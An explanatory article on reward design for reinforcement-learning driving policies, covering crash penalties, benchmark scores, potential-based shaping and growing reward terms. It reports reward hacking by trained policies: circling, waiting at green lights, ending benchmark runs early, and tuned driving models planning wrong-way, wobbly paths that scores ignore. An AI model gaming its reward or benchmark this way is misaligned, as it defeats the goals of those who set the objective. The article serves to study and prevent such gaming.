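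For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of how many times drinking above the usual legal limit raises the risk. American law allows sober drivers of that age on the road and forbids drunk ones, so the two rates give a rough idea of how much risk society accepts. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

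The exact distances are less reliable than the general result. Both rewards came from very short trips, of about 40 and 20 metres, which lowers the distance per crash. With the same odds on trips of 1 km, they would allow a crash every 26 km and every 6 km, still far less than the roughly 2,000 km that the comparison implies for the drunk teenager. The LeTS-Drive result also depends on penalizing the parked car for two full minutes of waiting. If the trip were cancelled without a penalty, staying parked would return 0, which is higher than the return for even a safe arrival.

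An indifference point describes the worst driving that the formula would score above not driving at all. It doesn't predict how a trained car will drive. Each of these rewards still gives a safe arrival more points than a crash, so training pushes towards fewer crashes.

The same method gives the crash penalty needed in the invented example. A lawful trip returns 40 points, a cancelled trip 0, and a crash halfway −230, including 30 points for time. If the trip is 5 km long, driving scores higher than cancelling for any car that averages more than about 31 km between crashes. Raising that threshold to the drunk teenager's 2,000 km would take a penalty of about 16,000 points. Raising it to the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, a figure cited by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, would take 6.6 million points, in a formula that gives 100 for arriving. The American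 average is probably too strict a threshold, since people who drive at that risk evidently think their trips worth making.

### Penalties that teach a car not to move

One reason researchers keep crash penalties low is that a high penalty can lead a policy to stop driving before it has learned to drive well. A policy drives badly at the start of training. In the invented example, if it crashes on half of its trips, its average return is −95, and it can raise that to 0 by never setting off. With a penalty of 16,000 points, staying parked would be better even for a policy that crashed only once in 300 trips. Once the car stops moving, it gains no more driving experience, so the policy may never learn that driving better would give a higher return.

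Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they consider it a training problem, not a reason to write a lenient objective. The penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car from driving depends on the car's current skill, and it would have to rise as the car improved. The true reward describes what people want, which does not change with the car's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating leniency as temporary reward shaping, with a collision weight that starts low and rises to its true value during training.

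The reply is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They list an empirical demonstration as future work.

Competitors in CARLA's public Leaderboard found that penalties could let even a fully developed car score higher by ending its run early. Under *Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, which was 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. A car that hit one vehicle in each quarter of the route would score 18 out of 100 if it stopped halfway (50 × 0.60²) but only 13 if it finished (100 × 0.60⁴). After this discovery, CARLA announced a new formula in March 2025, under which the same car scores about 21 at the halfway point and 26 at the end.

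### One red light, several prices

Benchmarks also have to set penalties for violations, and these vary widely. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, running a red light multiplies the score by 0.70 and hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50. The current version, 2.1, divides the score by 1 plus a sum of coefficients, which are 0.40 for running a red light, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian. For a single infraction, the two versions give almost the same score.

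In the nuPlan score of Karnchanachari and colleagues, causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress can each halve the score or reduce it to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average, with weights of 5 for keeping a safe time gap, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Braking too hard for a light that has just changed can therefore lower a car's score by an eighth, while running the light carries no penalty in itself.

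The table compares these scores with two of the reward functions. It leaves out whatever a car loses because a violation ends the drive.

| Formula | Running a red light | Hitting a vehicle | Red light as a share of the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | −30% of the score | −40% | 75% |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | −29% of the score | −41% | 69% |
| Tartu reward, at 36 km/h | −1 point | −2 points | 50% |
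| Wang and colleagues | −10 points | −50 points | 20% |
| nuPlan | 0 | −50% or −100%, if at fault | 0% |

Karnchanachari and colleagues do not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that nuPlan's records of the lights are unreliable. The researchers inferred the colours from the traffic, marking a light green if vehicles were moving through the junction and red if they were slowing down or standing in front of it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that these labels often contain errors, so a penalty based on them would sometimes punish lawful driving.

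In both CARLA formulas, the penalty for each new offence also shrinks as a car breaks more rules. Under version 2.1, running the first red light on a completed route lowers the score by 29 points out of 100, the second by 16 and the third by 10. This makes little difference when ranking finished cars, but a car trained on such a score would have less incentive to obey the law after each offence.

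It is hard to say which of these penalties is right. The collision term already accounts for the danger of running a red light, so a red-light penalty that includes this danger counts it twice. Knox and colleagues treat such overlaps as a warning sign, because the combined effect of overlapping terms is hard to understand. Without the overlap, the red-light penalty would cover only what is wrong with running the light when nobody gets hurt.

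### Legal penalties and money

Knox and colleagues found several obstacles to basing a self-driving car's penalties on those in traffic law. A driver who breaks the law may pay a fine, spend hours dealing with the police and the courts, or go to prison, and there is no obvious rate for converting one of these into another. The driver's penalty also leaves out the offence's effects on everybody else, including the police. Adding those effects could count some of them twice, since the collision term may already include part of the harm. The designer would also need the traffic laws and penalties of every region in a form that a program can use.

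The rest of the reward function has the same problem. Progress, comfort and collisions have no common unit, and researchers often choose the weights between them by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money. The return of a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including passengers, pedestrians and the company. The designer would estimate what people would pay to obtain or avoid outcomes that have no market price.

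One such estimate, for deaths, is the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation put at $11.6 million in 2020. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average. Government agencies use such values to decide, for example, whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

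Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, an invented figure. A 40-second wait at a red light then costs 22 cents. At $11.6 million per death, running the light is worth it only if it adds less than about a 1 in 52 million chance of killing someone. That standard is much stricter than any set by the surveyed rewards, and officials have already had to defend the $11.6 million figure in public.

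But at a junction that is certainly empty, the added risk is zero, so the 22 cents are enough to favour breaking the rule. Measuring penalties in money gives the designer a sensible price for danger but not for breaking the law itself. The designer could add the fine, but would then have to decide whether to count it in full or multiply it by the small chance that anyone notices the offence. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have, so a formula that used local answers would put a lower price on blocking a poor street than a rich one. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car on such an objective, and they offer it only as a possible direction. The main advantage of using money is that it replaces weights nobody can interpret with estimates that others can check and dispute.

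### A fine that works as a price

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco show what can happen when a penalty costs less than obeying the rule. *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), by the local news site Gazetteer SF, reports figures obtained from the city's transport agency. Waymo's cars received 4,178 tickets in 2025, up from 589 in 2024, and another 4,131 in 2026 by mid-July. The 8,309 tickets from 2025 and 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 each.

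The fleet grew over this period to more than 1,200 cars across the Bay Area, so the 2026 fines come to about $2 per car per day. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman as saying that the cost of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". Waymo says it pays its tickets "like any other driver", is working with the city on the problem and is continuously trying to improve.

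Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that most of the violations happened after a passenger got out, and that its cars typically stop in a restricted zone when the only alternatives are a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Some of these stops may well be the safest choice available, but the fine does not measure their effect on other people. Transit workers lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 because Waymo's cars parked illegally or collided with transit vehicles, according to figures from the city's transport agency in the same report.

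Fines are also a poor guide to how serious an offence is. In March 2025, robotaxis in California could get parking tickets but not tickets for moving violations, such as running a red light. A reward function that counted only fines would have deducted about $115 when a driverless car stopped in a bus stop and nothing when it ran a red light.

No public evidence shows that the objective of Waymo's cars includes fines, so the tickets don't show that the software trades off $115 against a passenger's convenience. Electrek found that three locations accounted for 1,234 of the tickets, about 15%, including 577 at one address near Fisherman's Wharf. Poorly chosen drop-off points or map errors could explain such clusters just as well. The fine still works as a price for the company, which can pay for each illegal stop and keep operating.

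## How a car can collect the reward without driving as intended

At the start of training, a policy steers and brakes almost at random, so it may never reach a destination ten minutes away, in which case it learns nothing from the 100 points for arriving. Designers get round this with reward shaping, which adds hints, or small rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as moving towards the destination or keeping to the lane. Knox and colleagues count the long delay before the reward for arriving among the main difficulties of reward design for driving, because it tempts designers to add hints.

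A hint rewards a behaviour even when it doesn't lead to a good drive. If the car can keep collecting that reward without arriving, training may teach it to do so instead of finishing the trip.

### Riding in circles

Suppose the reward includes a hint that gives the car one point for each metre it moves closer to its destination and deducts nothing when it moves away. The car can keep earning points by circling a block, because it gains points on the part of each lap that leads towards the destination and loses none on the rest. Arriving would end the drive, so the car would stop earning points.

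In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They recognised that their reward formula rewarded the circling.

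Klassen (2016) gives a smaller version with numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle starts at the first of four points along a road. Each move between neighbouring points loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth point to the goal, earns 100. The direct trip earns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each forward move between the points, which raises the direct trip to 106. But the bicycle now gains a net 2 points by moving forward and loses only 1 by moving back. With no time limit and no discounting, 107 of these round trips earn more than riding straight to the goal.

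### Hints that cancel out

The remedy is to charge the car for undoing progress exactly what it received for making it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered so far. When the car goes from situation s to situation s′, the hint is

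F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive through the situations s₀, s₁, … sₙ, the hints add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ. All of them cancel, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

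If the potential is zero wherever a drive ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the car started. The hints therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy without them is still the best policy with them. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the result is the same as long as the potential is bounded. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the boundedness condition explicitly.

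Klassen repairs the bicycle example by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still earns 3 extra points, but moving back now loses 3 extra points. The hints for a round trip add up to zero, so the bicycle loses 2 points on it, as it did without hints.

Discounting makes the cancellation harder to see. Suppose a car at point A on a roundabout can either exit, which ends the drive, or first drive a lap past points B and C. The potentials are 10 at A, 20 at B, 15 at C and 0 at the end of the drive. The discount factor is 0.9, much lower than usual, to make its effect visible.

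| Move | Hint | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 8 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 15 − 20 = −6.5 | −5.85 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 10 − 15 = −6 | −4.86 |
| A to the end | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −7.29 |
| Total | | −10 |

A car that leaves at once also receives −10, so the lap adds nothing to the car's total. The car gains 8 points by moving from A to B but loses them over the rest of the drive. The lap also delays the reward for arriving, so the car does worse overall by driving it.

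The γ in the formula is essential. If the designer discounts rewards but uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the lap earns 10 − 4.5 − 4.05 = 1.45 points, because the gain comes first and the later losses are discounted more. The 2017 CARLA reward consisted of plain differences like these.

The requirement that the potential be zero at the end matters a great deal in driving, because a drive can end in a crash as well as at the destination. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states it as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length. Suppose the potential is one point per metre covered on a 1 km trip, without discounting. A car that crashes halfway has collected 500 points in hints and loses them all in its last step. A car that arrives loses 1,000. The hints add up to zero for both cars, so their scores differ only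 by the underlying reward. If the designer leaves out this final deduction, the crashed car keeps its 500 points. That is why, under the 2017 CARLA reward, crashing halfway scored so far above staying parked.

### What the theorem does not promise

The guarantee holds for any potential, even an unhelpful one. A potential that rises as the car drives away from its destination would leave the best policy unchanged, but it could make that policy much harder to find. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a situation is the return that the best policy would obtain from there. This potential would make learning easy, but a designer who could calculate it would already have most of the solution, so in practice designers use rough estimates. For a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still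 needed.

The theorem also does not correct the underlying reward. If the best policy runs red lights at empty junctions, as it does under the invented reward for arriving, it will still run them after the designer adds perfectly constructed hints.

The cancellation can also remove a penalty the designer wanted to keep. In the 2017 CARLA reward, for example, the car loses points for driving onto the pavement but regains them when it leaves, so the penalty works as a hint. If driving on the pavement is bad in itself, the car should not get the points back.

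Ng and colleagues also proved that any hint of another form can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Rewarding a car at every step for being in the middle of its lane, or for driving at a certain speed, is such a hint.

### Waiting at green lights

The best-documented case in driving comes from Roach, a 2021 program that learns to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) call it the most popular program of its kind and retrain it on a newer version of the simulator. Handwritten rules determine the car's "desired" speed, position and direction at each moment, and Roach's reward adds up several terms that increase as the car gets closer to them.

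To teach the car to stop at red lights, the designers set the desired speed there to zero, so a car standing at a red light receives the full speed reward at every step. But CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, and some of the cars Jaeger and colleagues trained learned to stay where they were when the light turned green. They lost the speed reward during the short green phase and collected it again when the light turned red.

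Invented figures show why this can earn more reward. Suppose the speed term gives up to 1 point a second, and the light is red for 50 seconds of every minute. A car that waits through the red light misses up to 50 points. The other terms matter little here, since a car standing in its lane collects them too.

| What the car does | Points per minute |
|---|---|
| Stands at the light through red and green | 50 |
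| Drives on and matches the desired speed perfectly | 60 |
| Drives on like a beginner, at 0.7 points a second | 42 |
| Drives on fairly well, at 0.9 points a second | 54 |

Early in training, a car gets more reward by standing still than by moving off, although a perfect driver would get more by moving. Driving also risks a crash, which would end the drive and any further reward, while waiting at a light carries hardly any risk. Training improves a policy in small steps, and most small steps from standing still towards driving lower the return.

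These figures fit what Jaeger and colleagues saw. After about 2 million steps of training, a fifth of the total, a car stood still at a green light. Many of the training runs later got past this stage, but the cars still drove more slowly than usual as they approached a green light. In the researchers' illustrated example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second near the light and sped up to 5 after passing it. They presume that it was trying to catch the next red. In the invented example, a fairly good driver earns 50 points by standing through a red light and 45 by driving for the same 50 seconds, so slowing down a little to catch a red light would be worthwhile.

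The explanation for the slowing is less certain than the one for the waiting, because a cautious driver might also slow down for a light that could change. A direct test would be to stop rewarding speed while the car stands at a red light and see whether the slowing disappears.

A hint built from a potential would not have had this flaw. The car would have gained points once, for stopping at the red light, and lost them when the light turned green and the desired speed rose. The gains and losses over each further cycle would also have cancelled.

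The same reward caused a more serious failure when Jaeger and colleagues changed Roach's training to average 1,024 recorded steps for each adjustment instead of 256, which should make training steadier. Roach's average driving score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the cars stayed still, because a stationary car in the right place and pointing the right way collects the position and direction rewards and loses only the speed reward. The researchers suspect that averaging over more steps removed the random variation that had helped earlier cars out of this state. Cars trained with their replacement reward, which is given only for completing the route, did not get stuck in this way.

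Rules that define the desired state also limit how well the car can drive. Roach's route planner picks the places where the car must change lanes, and a drive ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. On a busy motorway, the car then has to either stop at a fixed point and wait for a gap or change lanes into another vehicle, and it often did the latter. The reward was only partly responsible. In the researchers' later versions, cars mostly followed the planner's lane even when the reward let them choose, apparently because the policy relied on a drawing of the route that it received as input.

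### The middle of the racetrack

Some hints reduce the car's performance without causing behaviour as strange as waiting at a green light. In one paper that Knox and colleagues reviewed, Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing video game with a reward for staying near the centre of the track. Racing drivers start a bend wide, cut to the inside and run wide again, because the gentler curve lets them go faster. Jaritz and colleagues reported that their cars did not find the best path, partly because the cars would "always try to remain in the track center".

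This loss is easy to miss because the hint may well make the car learn faster. The designer sees that improvement and has no reason to suspect that the hint has also lowered the best performance the car can reach.

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 papers clearly used reward shaping and two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the papers they studied most closely. None of the eight separated the shaping hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints left the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues discussed its drawbacks.

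Unless a paper separates the true reward from the hints, a reader cannot tell why a trained car drives badly. If the car crashes often, it may not have learned to collect the reward, or it may collect the reward very well and the reward is wrong. Comparing the returns would help, but only three of the eight papers reported them. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the hints as two formulas and reporting the return under each.

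Any reward term can arguably conflict with good driving. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues reply that fuel and crashes both matter in themselves, so with correct weights, a car that trades some of one for the other ends up better overall. But a car that gives up safety to stay in the middle of its lane gains nothing people want, because lane position doesn't matter in itself.

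They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers noticed such failures while tuning their rewards and fixed them before publication. Cars therefore probably learn to circle or stand still more often than the published papers show.

### Benchmark scores as targets

Researchers often use a benchmark score to judge how well a car drives, but the score can become less reliable once they optimise for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

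The competitors who gained by ending their CARLA runs early exploited a score in this way. Under the version 2.0 formula, if a car hits vehicles at regular intervals, its score rises until about the second collision and then falls, because each collision subtracts more than the stretch of road before it adds. A car that would hit 14 vehicles on a full route scores 5.1 out of 100 if it ends its run after the second collision and 0.08 if it finishes. It can end the run by driving more than 30 metres off its route, under the rules described in *SimLingo* (2025).

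Jaeger and colleagues estimate that a car that handled 84% of the 90 dangerous situations on a 10 km route would still commit about 14 infractions, so that number is not extreme for this benchmark. The best score under version 2.0 was 6.8, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

More recent examples involve models that first learn to copy human drivers and then go through reinforcement learning with a benchmark score, or something close to it, as the reward. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined several of them on NAVSIM, a benchmark that asks for a plan of the next four seconds. A simulated controller follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

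no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each part lies between 0 and 1. Nothing in it depends on the direction of travel. To confirm this, the researchers built 42 pairs of plans that matched in every scored respect, except that one plan in each pair went against the traffic for 8.8 metres on average. The average scores differed by 0.00002.

They then compared models before and after the reinforcement learning. The score does not include the last three measures in the table. The final one is how much the planned path wobbles, in radians.

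| Model | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Wobble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

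Both ReCogDrive models scored higher while keeping to their lanes less well, driving in the wrong direction more often and planning paths that were much less steady. Qwen-Drive showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, and its small change in wrong-way driving may be due to chance. NoRD improved on every measure. It started from a much lower score, so it had more room for ordinary improvement. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from planning odd ones.

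The wobble goes unpunished for two reasons. First, the comfort term only checks whether the motion stays within generous limits, and 0.14% of the plans failed it. Second, the controller smooths the plan before the program scores it. Tuning raised the small ReCogDrive model's peak planned acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Tests in a second simulator showed how much the gains depended on that controller. The models made a new plan every half-second for four seconds, in 288 difficult scenes. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road 66 times before tuning and 27 times after. When the simulator placed the car exactly where each plan put it, tuning raised the count from 26 to 111. Tuning also improved both ReCogDrive models with the controller and made them worse without it, while NoRD improved either way.

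In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of the tuned Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down shortly after the next half-second, but a new plan usually then replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. In 196 of 287 scenes, this happened at every update. Each plan looked sensible on its own, but the car kept delaying its braking. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that this caused the drop in score. The result shows only that the gain depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. It doesn't show that tuning made Qwen-Drive worse on a real road, because a real car has a controller too.

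On nuPlan the side effects were milder. Reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 model's closed-loop score by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its planned paths wobbled less. The simulated car's sharpest changes in acceleration became slightly harsher, but the pass-or-fail comfort term barely changed.

Some researchers now look for loopholes in a reward before they train on it. A Waymo benchmark has people rate up to three possible paths for each scene, then scores a model's path by how close it comes to the best-matching one at three and five seconds. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, saw two ways to exploit this score. A path could wander between the two scored moments, and a model could learn to aim for whichever highly rated path was easiest to match. For training, they scored every second from one to five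 and averaged over the rated paths, giving the better ones more weight. They tested with the official score, and their model improved from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 scenes it had not trained on.

### Checking for a loophole

A car may drive badly because its reward has a loophole or because it learned badly. To tell which, Knox and colleagues propose taking a drive in which the car did something undesirable, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

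The bicycle that rode back and forth fails this test, because removing one round trip lowers its return by 1 point. The car that ended its CARLA run after two collisions also fails. The Tartu car that drove round the end of the red stop line very probably does too, since waiting would have taken longer without avoiding any penalty. Zhu and colleagues' wrong-way plans score the same as their corrected versions, because the NAVSIM score neither directly rewards driving on the wrong side nor penalizes it.

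The test is harder to apply to the car at the green light, because changing one decision changes everything that follows. With the invented figures, moving off lowers the return if the car then drives like a beginner and raises it if the car drives fairly well. The designer therefore has to assume a level of skill for the driving after the correction, and should try both the car's present skill and the skill expected of it later. If waiting gives the higher return only at the present skill, better training may get the car moving, but if it does so even for a skilled driver, the formula has to change.

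## Why the list of reward terms keeps growing

When a trained car drives badly, the designer often adds a term to the reward, as Sisask and colleagues proposed after their cars drove round the red stop line. Each addition may be sensible, but the terms become harder to balance as they accumulate.

### What researchers put in their rewards

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms they found into four categories: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Researchers define the terms in each category in many ways. For safety, some subtract a fixed amount for any collision, while others vary the amount with the damage, the car's speed or what it hit. Some also penalise near misses or short gaps. Progress can mean reaching the destination, covering distance, driving fast, accelerating or overtaking. Nine of the reviewed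 papers had no comfort term, and fuel and other running costs were consistently missing.

The review of CARLA research by Delavari and colleagues distinguishes 16 kinds of reward term, plus a miscellaneous group. Counting the papers they list under some of the main ones gives these totals, out of about 100:

| Reward term | Papers |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 72 |
| Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
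| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Pointing along the lane | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering movements | 21 |
| Breaking traffic rules, such as running a red light | 7 |

Four more papers have no term for breaking traffic rules but end the drive when the car breaks one. The miscellaneous group includes rewards for reaching a gap in traffic at the right moment and penalties for letting a pedestrian come too close.

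Most of these terms need at least one number, and some need several. The reward in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has at least 16 constants, from 5 for a collision to 0.03 for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

Both reviews compare separate papers, so they don't show one reward growing over time. But many papers cover a single task, such as merging onto a motorway, and a car that has to do every task would need terms from many of them. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest combining general terms with ones for particular situations, but this would also require a way to switch between situations during a drive.

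### A rule needs a definition that a program can check

"Stop at red lights" is clear to a human driver, but a programmer has to specify where the car should stop, when it should start braking and what counts as having stopped.

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained a simulated car that passengers could ask to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. The car controlled only its speed, which it could change once a second. The researchers penalised it for failing to brake or stop within fixed distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings, which made it stop too early. When they shortened the distances, the car avoided the penalty entirely and learned to break the rules.

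No single distance suits every speed, because on a dry road a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 28 metres from 50 km/h. The one-second steps may also have helped the car avoid the penalty. At 50 km/h, a car moves 14 metres between decisions and could pass through a short braking zone in that time.

Braoui and colleagues replaced the fixed distances with a virtual lead vehicle. When a light turns yellow or red, or the system detects a pedestrian, the simulator places an imaginary vehicle of zero length at the stop line. The car then has to approach it as it would approach a real vehicle standing in its lane. The reward already had a term for this, based on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the car is closing it. Below two seconds, the fast-driving reward adds

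2 × ln(time to collision / 2)

which is about −1.4 at one second and −2.8 at half a second. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the two-second limit is 17 metres away at 30 km/h and 28 metres away at 50 km/h. The penalty therefore starts earlier when the car is going faster, without a separate rule for each speed.

The car had no collisions in 25 test drives in each of the fast and comfortable modes. Braoui and colleagues report speeds, gaps and collisions but no count of red-light violations, so these drives give only indirect evidence of how reliably the car stopped. The new definition also doesn't handle every yellow light. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop before the virtual vehicle if the light turns yellow when the car is 15 metres from the line, so a designer who wanted to use this method more widely would have to add an exception.

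Even a penalty for standing still needs exceptions. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) describes a car in the CARLA simulator that loses points if it drives slower than 0.6 metres per second for more than 1.75 seconds in the early stages of training, or 1.25 seconds later. The penalty does not apply when the car is waiting within 20 metres of a red light or, in most stages, during the first four seconds of a drive. In heavier traffic, it would need further exceptions for a car in a queue 30 metres from the light and for one waiting for a pedestrian.

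Comfort is harder to define than either of these. Abouelazm and colleagues note that the industry standard measures vibrations in the passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, which makes it impractical for a taxi that often changes passengers or drives empty. It would also miss the fear that passengers can feel when a driver brakes late but stops safely, which Knox and colleagues describe. Asking passengers to rate each ride might capture this, but people's reports are biased and constant surveys would be annoying. Knox and colleagues wonder if it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again.

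### Each new term has to be weighed against the others

A reward with n terms contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of terms that the car may have to trade off against each other. With 5 terms there are 10 pairs, and with 12 there are 66. A thirteenth term adds 12 more pairs.

A new penalty for hard braking, like a higher penalty for travel time, can leave an existing red-light penalty too small.

The designer cannot set all of these trade-offs separately. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, so 12 terms leave 11 free choices, which determine the other 55 trade-offs. If a designer decides that running a red light is as bad as a 200-second delay, and that one hard stop is as bad as a 10-second delay, the reward makes running a red light as bad as 20 hard stops. The designer may never have considered that comparison, and might disagree with it.

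Adding a reward term can come with changes to the weights of existing terms, as in *QuickLAP* (2025), a study of how cars can learn preferences from people's words and actions. In a simulated scenario with a traffic cone, the researchers set the intended weights to 5 for speed, 2.5 for the lane, 20 for staying on the road and 40 for avoiding the cone. When they added a puddle with a weight of 1, they also reduced the lane weight to 1.5 and halved the weights for the road and the cone. In two other scenarios with a puddle and other cars, they used the original weights for the lane, road and cone. The puddle alone therefore did not force the changes, but the researchers evidently did not regard the weights for lanes and cones as fixed.

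*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on traffic rules one at a time, partly to avoid choosing weights in advance to balance them against each other. But with no reward for reaching the destination, the expected future reward fell as the car approached it, because fewer steps remained to earn reward. The researchers then added a term for progress, with its own weight.

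Not every pair of reward terms causes trouble in practice. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes a policy trained to respond to different reward settings. Changing one setting at a time gave largely independent control over different aspects of the car's driving, except for lane alignment, which the other terms mostly determined. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner whose reward covers distance to other road users, progress and comfort. Changing the weights of these terms affected the planner's test results only slightly, but removing whole terms made the results noticeably worse.

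These results suggest that a reward with few terms, or terms that rarely conflict, can work with imprecise weights. The number of pairs is best understood as the number of possible conflicts. A designer still has to find out which ones matter, and a pair that seldom conflicts in tests may conflict in an unusual situation on the road.

### Terms that count the same thing twice

New terms often overlap with old ones. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car. A crash that damages the car triggers both. If the collision penalty already includes $5,000 of damage to the car, the repair penalty subtracts the same $5,000 again.

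Neither penalty can replace the other, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears the car out. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then dropping repairs, which the repair penalty already covers. This removes the overlap but leaves three terms instead of two.

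Overlapping reward terms are easy to find in the CARLA research. Seven papers in the review by Delavari and colleagues have both a term for keeping to a desired speed and a speed penalty. There are also separate terms for moving away from the lane centre, pointing the wrong way, crossing a lane marking and leaving the road. A car that drifts off the road could trigger all four.

Some overlaps are less obvious. A reward proportional to speed at each moment duplicates a reward proportional to distance covered, because speed added up over time is distance. A designer who includes both has given distance more weight. Adding a penalty for each second of travel creates a third term that encourages the car to hurry.

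Progress and safety are hard to separate for another reason. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a parked car has to move to reach its destination, but the risk rises as soon as it does.

### Driving in snow

Even well-defined terms that don't overlap may need different weights in different conditions. In snow, for example, simple physics gives a rough idea of how much the car should slow down.

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it starts to brake plus the distance it covers while braking:

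d = vt + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time, μ is the friction between the tyres and the road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the car stops in about 28 metres on a dry road, where friction is about 0.7. On snow with a friction of 0.2, it needs about 63 metres. If an obstacle appears 28 metres ahead, the car stops just in time on the dry road but hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h on snow. To stop within 28 metres on snow, it has to drive at no more than about 31 km/h.

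A designer might therefore add a flat penalty for driving faster than 30 km/h in snow. But the right speed also depends on how far ahead the car can see, the slope and the tyres. The same formula gives these maximum speeds for stopping within the visible distance:

| Road conditions | Visible distance | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 28 m | 50 km/h |
| Snow, level | 28 m | 31 km/h |
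| Snow, 5% downhill | 28 m | 28 km/h |
| Snow, level, with better tyres (friction 0.3) | 28 m | 37 km/h |
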